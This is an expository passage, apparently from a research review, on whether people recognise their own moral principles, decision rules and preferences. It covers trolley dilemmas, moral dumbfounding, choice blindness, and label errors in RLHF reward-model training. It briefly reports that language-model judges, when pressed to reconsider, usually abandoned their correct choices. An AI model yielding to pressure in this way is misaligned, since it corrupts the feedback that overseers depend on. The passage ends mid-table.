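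People found the action principle easy to state and to accept. They may have had it in mind when they rated the stories, but they could also have worked it out from seeing the two stories side by side. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at showing that people did not reason from a principle than at showing that they did.

Hauser and colleagues had already collected a larger set of judgments from about 5,000 people on the same website. Of these, 89% thought it was permissible for Denise to turn a runaway train away from five people and toward one, while 11% thought it was permissible for Frank to shove a man in front of it. The same pattern appeared in every national, religious, age and educational group large enough to test. Among people who approved of Denise's action but not Frank's and gave usable explanations, only 30% could name any factual difference between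 the stories that explained their verdicts. The figure was 41% for people who had read some moral philosophy and 27% for everyone else.

The Denise and Frank stories differ in several ways, so Hauser and colleagues also used two stories that differ only in intention. Ned and Oscar can each flip a switch to send the train onto a side track. In Ned's story, a man's body will stop the train, while in Oscar's, a heavy object will stop it and a man is standing in front of the object. When people judged just one of these stories, 56% approved of Ned's action and 72% of Oscar's. Of the 23 people who judged the two actions differently and gave a usable answer when asked why, only 3 could explain the difference.

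Even those 23 were difficult to find. When people saw both stories in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts, so the researchers contacted people again an average of 20 weeks after their first verdict and showed them the other story. Hauser and colleagues think people repeated their answers because the stories looked so similar. But the comparison with grammar also looks weakest here. The distinction between Ned and Oscar mostly disappeared when people could compare the two stories, whereas hearing "a big red ball" doesn't make "a red big ball" sound acceptable.

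Another problem is that the researchers set aside 45 of 68 explanations of Ned and Oscar because at least one coder thought they were blank or added assumptions to the story. Across the study, these assumptions included the idea that a man's body cannot stop a train. Someone who believes that has a good reason to treat Ned and Oscar differently, since turning the train would save nobody in Ned's case. The researchers suspect that people add assumptions because they can't otherwise explain their verdicts. They could be right, but we can't tell from an explanation given afterwards whether the person already held the assumption when they made the judgment.

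### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

A similar dispute surrounds *moral dumbfounding*, in which people keep a moral judgment although they cannot give a reason for it. The name comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), which reports interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. The students heard a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation from college who decide to have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students also heard a story about cannibalism, and the experimenters invited them to drink juice that had touched a sterilized cockroach and to sign away their souls.

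An interviewer argued against the students' reasons. If they mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, for example, the interviewer could reply that the story had ruled out pregnancy. The share who said that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable rose from 20% to 32%. The other 68% still judged it unacceptable, and some said things like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt concluded that such judgments come from a flash of revulsion and that people look for reasons afterwards.

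Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the students had reasons all along because they didn't believe the story. In their first study, 24 students rated how believable the story's claims were from 0 to 100. The claim that Julie and Mark would keep the secret averaged 83. The claim that their relationship would not suffer averaged 25, and the claim that nobody would suffer bad consequences averaged 20.

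They then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the interviewer's rebuttal changed their minds, and 13 of them then agreed that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by the usual test. Yet all 21 said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences. Many had also dropped reasons that the rebuttal didn't address, such as that the act could have caused harm, which is why driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home safely. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would occur.

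In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no such reason. Only 14 of 53 students believed that Julie and Mark's act was harmless and also thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still called the act wrong. In interviews, one withdrew that verdict, one gave up the view that only harm matters, and one said he had just been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

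McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, reply that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it led to the judgment. They imagine a man who turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, he agrees, but the crowd was not why he declined. They also point out that interviewers who confront people with their inconsistencies put them under pressure too, and that this pressure could have reduced the count from four to one.

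In the largest of their three studies, 502 people explained their verdict on Julie and Mark in their own words and answered Royzman's questions about harm and norms. Based on their answers to those questions, 418 had a possible reason to object. Only 208 of the 418, about half, had also given that reason in their own words. But 66 of the 125 people who ended up seeing nothing wrong also had a possible reason by this measure. Some of them may have expected the relationship to suffer without thinking that this made the act immoral.

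How common dumbfounding is therefore depends on who counts as having a reason. Of the 502 people, 18% chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". That answer was chosen by 11% of the 84 people without a reason by Royzman's test, and by 18% of the 294 who had not both agreed with a reason and stated it. The second standard is stricter about what counts as a reason, but it treats people who have a reason and can't express it as having none, so using it to test whether people know more than they can say assumes the answer.

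McHugh and colleagues also tried an even stricter standard, counting an objection based on harm only if the person applied it consistently, for instance by condemning boxing and contact sports too. This raised the rate to 20%, but the standard is too strict, because a person can accept that boxers risk injury and still object to siblings risking their family relationships.

*Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) reported similar rates in earlier experiments, with 17% of responses in interviews and 16% to 20% on a computer. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested people in China and India, and a group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Depending on the group and the story, between 9% and 38% said the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason.

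This answer may not mean that people had no reason for their judgment to begin with. In one of their stories, someone pushes a person off a bridge to save five others, and between 19% and 26% of each group said this was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. An obvious reason is that the push kills someone. These people had just read several counterarguments, so they may have meant that they couldn't think of a reason that would withstand those arguments.

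### Principle, bias or unspoken reason

When someone sticks to a moral judgment without a stated reason, the judgment may come from a sound principle they can't put into words, a bias, or a reason the experimenter refused to accept. All three can sound the same in an interview, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

If people have a reason that the experimenter dismissed, their verdict should depend on it. Royzman and colleagues found that students who doubted that Julie and Mark's relationship would survive were much more likely to have condemned the act four weeks earlier. Once the researchers accounted for this doubt, disgust did not reliably predict condemnation. But the researchers concede that people may expect harm because they already think the act is wrong. A better test would give some people a version of the story with a more believable happy ending than others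 get. If people condemn the act because they fear harm, fewer should condemn it when the happy ending is easier to believe.

A hidden principle should also predict verdicts on new stories with different details. The intention principle did this in six pairs of stories, which is good evidence that the verdicts are systematic. To show that people would endorse the principle, researchers would have to explain it to them, let them compare the cases, and see whether they still judge them differently. The results for Ned and Oscar are discouraging, though the people in that study had not heard the principle explained.

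The pattern may not come from a specifically moral rule. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the differences between acting and not acting, and between means and side effects, also affect nonmoral judgments. Their evidence suggests that these differences affect moral judgments through the nonmoral ones. For example, people may blame Evan more than Jeff because they see Evan as more of a cause of the man's death. Whether this is a bias depends on whether they are right about the cause.

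Bias is the more likely explanation when a person's verdict depends on something they consider irrelevant, such as the order of two stories, which can sway even professional philosophers. This seems true of the people who disowned the contact principle. But disowning a principle doesn't prove that it's a bias, because people can also give up a good principle when they can't think of a defense for it, much as Royzman's students dropped their reasons under pressure.

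People may learn some verdicts without learning the reasons for them. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* explains dumbfounding this way, arguing that people call taboo acts wrong and change the subject, so they get little practice in explaining why. A verdict learned this way may be right or wrong. A child who learns never to eat a certain mushroom may be right without being able to say why. To find out whether the child is right, one has to study the mushroom.

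### What people count as fair

Researchers can test judgments about who should receive help more directly, using policy capturing. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, had 747 people recruited online make ten choices each between two invented people, such as who should get a small tuition stipend or who should lose a ventilator. The descriptions listed eight features, including age, occupation, criminal history, race and upbringing. The researchers also asked directly how much the features mattered, and the answers broadly matched the choices. As in the studies of homes and movies, people seem to report what influenced them fairly well when someone else lists the features.

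How people weighed a feature depended on what they were allocating. They were more likely to give palliative care to the old than to the young, but more likely to give life-saving resources to the young. They thought it fair to consider someone's upbringing when allocating affordable housing, but not when allocating a COVID medication. A general statement such as "the young should come first" would therefore describe the same person's judgments correctly for life-saving resources and wrongly for palliative care.

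Respondents almost universally treated race as something to ignore when the description mentioned it, yet Hannan and colleagues found racial bias that worked indirectly, through the criminal justice system. This bias appeared for every service and among respondents of all political affiliations.

Such a bias can arise even when people report their weights accurately. Suppose a respondent gives race no weight and counts a criminal record heavily against an applicant. If police arrest Black people more often than White people for the same conduct, the respondent's choices will favor White applicants overall. The respondent might not foresee this, much as Booth's participants chose sensible-looking points without seeing how they would add up. Asking about one feature at a time would not reveal the problem, but showing the respondent who would receive the stipends might.

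## Whether people recognize principles they did not write

The people who judged Ned and Oscar differently never heard the intention principle explained, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted it. Economists have tested whether people accept rules for choosing between gambles. They show participants a rule, point out which of their own choices break it, and see whether participants change their choices or reject the rule.

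### Arguments for and against a rule

The most disputed of these rules is *independence*, which many people also broke in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment. Roughly, it means ignoring whatever two options have in common when choosing between them. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that leads many people to break this rule. In this version, one random ticket out of 100 decides the prize.

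| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice: D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, which breaks the rule. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person picks, and on the first 11 tickets A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice depends on the rule, broke it when Allais gave him a problem of this kind. He later changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais did not think it was an error. A guarantees a fortune, and a cautious person can reasonably refuse to risk it. Someone choosing between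 C and D will probably win nothing either way, so D's bigger prize may be worth one more chance in a hundred of losing.

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested how ordinary people respond to the two arguments. They gave 29 people a pair of problems like these. Those who had broken the rule then read Savage's argument, those who had followed it read Allais's, and everyone chose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, other people rated both arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then mostly chose as Savage recommends.

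The experiments were small and used imaginary money, but the main result has held up. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two recent experiments with many more people, in which violations of the rule also persisted after participants were given the arguments for it.

The result is harder to interpret. People who kept their choices may have understood the rule and rejected it, or may not have followed the argument. Those who switched may have been convinced or deferred to the experimenter. Slovic and Tversky also gave people arguments about only one pair of choices at a time, so they did not learn whether people wanted to follow the rule in general.

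### Accepting a rule before breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked about the rule first. They explained six rules to 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, using colored circles to stand for lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Under one rule, transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. Under another, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, someone who would choose black from black, gray and white should still choose black when white is removed.

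For each rule, people could let the computer use it to make a choice for them or make that choice themselves. They did not know which lotteries would come up, and the decision could determine what they earned, so they had a reason to reject rules they disagreed with. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of every rule in the same format. The reverse of transitivity, for example, says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should choose C over A.

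People accepted the real rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones 11% of the time. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which the researchers had selected because people often break the rules on them. In one case, the black lottery offered a 20% chance of $10, the gray a 40% chance of $6, and the white a 20% chance of $7. Some people chose black from all three but gray when the choice was only between black and gray. White is worse than black because it offers a smaller prize at the same odds, but its presence may make black look more attractive.

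At the end, people saw each conflict laid out, with the rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. The wording was neutral, and they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

| Response | Conflicts with a real rule (468) | Conflicts with a reversed rule (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
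| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a real rule, they kept the rule almost four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. If so, these people recognized a principle they had not written and were not following.

This is a stronger test than Slovic and Tversky's. The argument against people's choices came from a rule they had already accepted, so they were less likely to be deferring to an expert. They could also settle the conflict by abandoning the rule. Most importantly, the reversed rules show how often people accept any rule they see, or change their choices to match it.

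The difference between the two columns also appears among people who had accepted both a rule and its reverse. This group is a useful check because people who accept a reversed rule may be unusually confused, which could make comparing the columns misleading. People in this group changed their choices to fit the real rule in 40% of conflicts and to fit the reversed one in 19%. When they learned that the two rules contradicted each other, most dropped one, nearly always the reversed one.

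Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, and that difference could be chance. Their endorsements would therefore not have helped anyone predict their choices. An assistant meant to choose well for them might still do better to follow the rule, since many of them preferred it once they had seen both the rule and their own choices.

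### How much depends on the rule

The rules differed widely around the 47% average. People changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but in only 29% of conflicts with *dominance*, the rule that you should take the lottery with the better chance of winning at least any given amount. Dominance was the most widely accepted of the six rules, at 90%, but 85% of the people who accepted it later broke it at least once.

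Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the data, accounting for some people contributing many more conflicts than others. They found a reliable difference between real and reversed rules for only two of the six, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They conclude that people do not see violations of the other four as mistakes, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. One of the four says that a person who picks A over B should do so every time. People changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with this rule, but so few had accepted its reverse that there were only seven conflicts with the reversed rule to compare.

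Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people who break Allais's rule, independence, are rejecting it. But people dropped that rule in only 16% of conflicts. In 47% they left the conflict alone, as one would expect if they couldn't see why the rule and their choices clashed. Bayle and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that independence and dominance both involve more complicated reasoning about probabilities than transitivity does. A person can find a rule appealing and still not recognize a case of it that is shown on the screen.

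Online participants were less discriminating. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the experiment with 500 people, testing only the independence rule. Bayle and colleagues ran a version about irrelevant alternatives with 451 people.

| Experiment | Accepted the rule | Accepted its reverse | Changed choices to fit the rule | Changed choices to fit its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, six rules | 85% | 11% | 47% | 20% |
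| Online, independence | 75% | 25% | 31% | 31% |
| Online, irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 51% | 21% | 7% |

(The last row's figures for changed choices are averages across people, while the others are shares of all conflicts.)

Since 78% and 51% add up to 129%, at least 29% of the participants in the last experiment accepted both a rule and its exact opposite. Some were probably not paying attention. People may also have accepted rules because doing so spared them a decision. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who did worse on questions about the instructions were more likely to accept the reversed rule.

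These rates determine how strongly accepting a rule indicates that it is right for the person. Suppose an AI system shows someone either a rule that is right for them or its reverse, with equal probability, and they accept it. At the laboratory rates, the chance that they saw the right rule is 85/(85 + 11), or 89%. At the rates in the last row, it is 78/(78 + 51), or 60%, not much above the 50% before they answered. Nearly all the difference comes from how many people accepted the wrong rule, because the share who accepted the right one is similar in both cases.

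Changing one's choices to fit a rule isn't always a sign of careful thought either. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants a test whose questions had tempting wrong answers. People who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped it in 17%. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. The less reflective group may have liked the rule more, or they may have been more willing to assume it was more reliable than their own judgment.

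### Showing people what the rule would cost them

People may accept a rule more readily when nobody has shown them a good reason to break it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design with this in mind. They left out the reversed rules, because a sensible rule looks better next to a silly one. They also chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules, such as these two, which depend on the same random draw:

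| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%, so dominance favors the first. But in the last column, a person who took the first lottery wins nothing and learns that the second would have paid €30. Someone who dreads that outcome might take the second lottery on purpose. That choice brings a 62% chance of a smaller regret, from one of the two middle columns. When economists offered a similar pair with smaller prizes in 1992, 42% of people took the worse lottery.

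Herweg and colleagues also let everyone reconsider all their choices and all four rules, whether or not the two conflicted. Nielsen and Rehbeck had let people reconsider only if they had accepted a rule and broken it, so anyone who had rejected a rule from the start could not confirm that they meant to break it.

With these changes, people were less enthusiastic about the rules. Initial acceptance ranged from about 40% to over 80% across the rules. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person later corrected it and finally accepted the rule, and intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and finally did not accept it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. Roughly half of the participants could be classified overall, and 52% of those had intentionally broken at least one rule.

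"Intentional" may be too strong for some of them, since a person who never understood a rule would also keep breaking it and decline to accept it. The experiment included no reversed rules, so it can't show how many of the people who said yes would have said yes to anything. Still, it suggests that some of the earlier agreement depended on the examples. An AI system that asks people to approve a general statement could get a different answer by adding one awkward case.

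### Values and opinions drafted by AI

Rules of rational choice are precise, so a researcher can reverse one and be sure the result means the opposite. Statements about people's values are much vaguer, and research has mostly measured whether people approve of them.

In the scheme that Klingefjord and colleagues propose, people check the values card that a chatbot has written about them and also look at other people's cards. For a particular situation, such as a user asking for advice about an abortion, a participant reads about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and says whether that person has become wiser. The answers form a *moral graph*. Each link connects two cards for a particular situation and points to the one that people considered wiser. An AI system could then act on the values that the links lead to.

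Five hundred Americans tried this process on three deliberately divisive questions. Afterwards, 89% said it had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others had not voted their own value the wisest. The second result is more impressive, because accepting an outcome that favors someone else's value takes some tolerance, whereas people could edit their own card until they liked it. Neither figure measures whether the cards were accurate. A card might describe a more thoughtful person than the one who approved it, and people comparing cards could have partly been choosing the better-written one.

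Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, studied groups instead of individuals. People in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on a public question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common view, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The group saw the drafts with the best predicted rankings, criticized the winning draft, and received a revised version. Group members preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time.

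The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, and 56% is a modest lead over them. But the comparison gave people an alternative to choose, which a simple approval question does not. It shows that the AI was slightly better at drafting statements than an ordinary member of the public. Members could still prefer a statement that did not capture what each of them thought, because they knew a group statement was a compromise.

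*Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, presents a method for producing several statements that together represent a whole population. People first describe their opinions in their own words. A language model then predicts how strongly each person would agree with a given statement, and also writes new statements that a large group should like. The procedure picks a statement, sets aside the people it represents, and repeats this with those who remain, so that a large enough minority gets its own statement. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five resulting statements.

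That number would mean more if compared with the share of people who felt represented by a statement meant for somebody else. Nearly everyone would probably accept "Chatbots should be helpful but respect privacy," but it wouldn't distinguish one person's values from another's. As with the reversed rules, a high acceptance rate is informative only if people also reject the wrong statement.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes to its Model Spec from its collective alignment project and declined others. The participants never checked the proposals, so the project is evidence about what can be drafted from people's judgments, but not about whether they would recognize the draft as theirs.

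People also seem to think well of moral advice written by AI. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, used dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated advice from OpenAI's model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's. The raters judged how good the advice seemed, and there was no answer key for "correct". They also did not have to adopt the advice, and a person can admire advice without sharing the values behind it, so these ratings are weaker evidence of endorsement than the other results.

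### Statements that people should reject

Only a few studies give people a real chance to be wrong about a statement. The reversed rules do this best, because accepting both a rule and its reverse is an error whatever the person wants. The students and doctors who tried to pick out their own attribute weights from among other people's could also be wrong, by choosing someone else's. In *AI and My Values*, nobody knew which of the two value charts was correct, so the researchers could not count errors.

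The same check would be easy to run on AI-written statements. A researcher could show some people the card a chatbot wrote about them and others a card written about a stranger, or change one important line and see who notices. For the traveler, half the drafts could say "you pay about $30 to avoid each hour in an airport" and the other half could say $90. If about as many people agree with the $90 version as with the $30 version, their agreement is very weak evidence of what they would pay.

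## Accepting preferences and descriptions that are not one's own

Since 2005, psychologists have run experiments in which a person makes a choice, the experimenter secretly switches the record of it, and the person then explains the choice they supposedly made. Failing to notice the switch is called *choice blindness*.

### Switched faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point at the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After the person pointed, the experimenter laid both photographs face down, slid the copy from behind the chosen one across the table, and covered the original with a sleeve. The person picked up the face they had just rejected and explained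 why they had chosen it.

People noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including those they said afterwards they had suspected, the total was at most 26%. They noticed no more switches when the two faces looked very different, but slightly more when they had unlimited time to choose. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have noticed such a switch.

Participants explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some of their reasons fit only the photograph they were now holding, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blond woman. Others fit only the original choice, such as her smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn.

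*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* concludes that poor memory alone does not produce the effect. People also had no reason to expect a trick, and Johansson and colleagues are sure that most would have spotted the switches if asked to look for them.

### Reversed moral opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions, because few people care much which of two strangers is prettier. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

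When people turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a strip of paper came off the page and stuck there, exposing reversed versions of some statements. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden from monitoring email now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three ratings, two of which now belonged to reversed statements.

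| What the experimenters switched | Noticed at once | Noticed at once or reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13% | at most 26% |
| Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues | 49% | 50% |

People caught more of these switches than they did with faces, but 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unmistakably at least once for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. People were more likely to notice when their ratings were more extreme, but still missed 31% of the reversals when they had marked 1 or 9. Those who said their moral opinions were generally strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

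The people who noticed mostly blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. This suggests that others went along partly because a mark in one's own handwriting is normally good evidence of what one thinks.

Haidt concluded from the story of Julie and Mark that moral judgments start as gut feelings. Hall and colleagues also see a problem for this idea, because if it were right, the reversed statements should have felt wrong.

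### When the false record sticks

A false record can also change what people later prefer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites experiments in which experimenters switched people's choices between faces and the switch carried over into later choices. In other experiments Wu cites, secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people came to like an option more after an experimenter falsely presented it as their choice.

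False records of people's answers may also distort their memories. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The experimenters altered some of the answers, discussed them with each person as if they were genuine, and then tested the person's memory again. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* lists distorted memories among the reported effects of false records.

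Hall and colleagues suggest that people persuade themselves, since people supply all the arguments for the reversed view. This would make a mistaken description hard to catch later. If an assistant wrongly tells a traveler that they prefer early flights, and the traveler thinks of reasons why, the traveler's next few bookings may seem to confirm the description.

However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behavior that they register some of the switches they don't report. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* also describes unconscious detection.

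### Switched answers in AI feedback

Wu applied the method to the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty online participants each read 20 pairs of AI answers from a public training dataset and picked the better answer in each. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. They reported only 18 of the 200 switches, leaving 91% undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four.

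The design made the switches hard to catch. Participants had seen the two answers side by side when choosing, but the justification page displayed only one, without its A or B label. The 91% includes people who noticed something and didn't say so. Criticizing the displayed answer counted as detection only if the person said it was not the one they had picked. By a broader count that included a final questionnaire, 40% of participants showed some awareness. Nine of them described the switching in the questionnaire after reporting none of it at the time.

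AI raters, with manual checks, sorted the justifications by which answer they fitted:

| Justification | Share of the 200 switches |
|---|---|
| Fitted the answer the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the answer on the page | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |
| Reported the switch | 9% |

One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then displayed a different answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". More often, though, participants gave justifications that fitted their original choice.

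In many of the choices, participants probably liked the two answers about equally, which would give them less reason to notice a switch. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance.

The 91% also does not estimate how many labels in real training data are wrong. Labelers' clicks normally go into the data unchanged, and Wu switched only what people saw afterwards. The result does suggest that if something else corrupted the record, asking labelers to explain their choices would catch few of the errors. Wu describes one such case, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

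AI judges have a different weakness, which is giving in to pressure. Wu told 15 language models, all now outdated, that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, because their real choice was still in the conversation. But when Wu described the choice correctly and urged the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

### How many wrong labels it takes

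To test how corrupted records affect training, Wu took 160,800 comparisons, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of them, and trained reward models on the result. Wu measured the strength of a reward model's signal as the average gap between the scores it gives to preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were swapped for a model with 2 billion.

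Swapping labels only slightly reduced the share of test pairs that the model ordered correctly, which is the usual measure of quality. In the smaller model, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain this. Suppose travelers choose the direct flight 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If 30% of the labels are swapped at random, the direct flight will win 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27%, or 59%, of the comparisons in the data. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks to about 0.37.

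A smaller gap does no harm by itself, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but other errors in the reward model can outweigh it more easily. When Wu had the corrupted models pick the best of up to 64 answers, their picks got worse as corruption increased. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the picks were no better than random. Yet the scores these models gave their picks kept rising as the number of answers grew.

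The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Human mistakes probably cluster in the close pairs, so they could do more damage than random errors. But the bigger of Wu's two models tolerated more wrong labels, and companies use much bigger models.

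### What a missed switch implies

Missing a switch does not show that the first choice was arbitrary, just as a diner who eats the wrong soup without comment may still have preferred the one they ordered. Wu's participants didn't complain, but they often justified the answer they had really chosen, so their original choice still affected what they said. Hall's participants mostly argued for their ratings of unaltered statements but objected to about half of the reversed ones. If their ratings had been arbitrary, they would have objected to both about equally often.

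Still, a person's agreement with a statement is weak evidence that the statement is true of them. The arithmetic is the same as for the reversed lottery rules. If correct and reversed records are equally common, and people accept all the correct ones and half of the reversed ones, as with the moral issues, an accepted record has a 67% chance of being correct (100/(100 + 50)). If they accept 91% of the reversed ones, as in Wu, the chance is 52% (100/(100 + 91)).

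A good explanation is weaker evidence of a real preference than one might expect, because people explained the switched faces just as well as the ones they had chosen. Projects that learn from labelers' reasons as well as their rankings, as OpenAI's did, therefore have reason to keep every answer on the screen while labelers write their explanations.

### Descriptions that fit everyone

People can also agree with a description that is true of them but would also be true of almost anyone. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949), a psychologist gave each of 39 students a personality test and, a week later, a typed description with the student's name on it. All the descriptions contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

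The students rated how well the description captured their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5 and 18 gave it a 4, and the average was about 4.3. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. The effect is easy to reproduce. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reports on 2,269 psychology students who took a fake test online. Of these students, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above neutral, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work.

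Forer's students reasonably agreed with the statements, since nearly everyone is sometimes self-critical, but they mistook their agreement for proof that the test worked. One student accepted only five of the statements and still rated the test 4 out of 5.

The students were more discerning about individual statements. All but one accepted the line about self-criticism, but only 12 accepted "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic." Forer concluded that rating a description as a whole is more misleading than checking each statement, and that a description needs statements that distinguish one person from another.

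### Profiles and predictions from AI

An AI label does not seem to make people more skeptical. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would invest, supposedly based on AI, astrology or a personality test. For the reference group in the analysis, women with a bachelor's degree who received favorable predictions, the AI version scored 5.1 out of 7 for validity, and astrology scored 0.66 points lower. Unfavorable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favorable ones, whatever their supposed source. Participants could not check the predictions against anything they remembered, so the ratings mostly measure how plausible and welcome the predictions sounded.

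Real AI profiles may have the same appeal. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had a language model read the workplace messages and meeting transcripts of 20 people and fill in a questionnaire about how each person communicates. The model consistently overrated socially desirable traits, and people are least likely to dispute errors of that kind.

The participants had already filled in the same questionnaire themselves, and the profile linked each score to quotations from their own conversations. The quotations helped them spot mistakes but also led them to revise some of their own answers. They may have learned something about themselves or simply deferred to the AI. The experiment didn't include a deliberately wrong profile for comparison, so it can't show which happened.

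In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), students saw a profile of themselves as learners next to its opposite, and 14 of 23 picked the one meant for them, which is not reliably better than guessing. With so few students, the study could easily have missed some real ability to recognize the right profile.

### Measuring whether people reject what is false

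Mixing in altered statements, or other people's statements, would show how often participants reject false ones. One part of *AI and My Values* comes close to this. Its 20 participants read AI-written answers to questions about values and rated each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), without knowing how the AI had produced it.

| Whom the AI was imitating | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Personal questions |
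|---|---|---|---|
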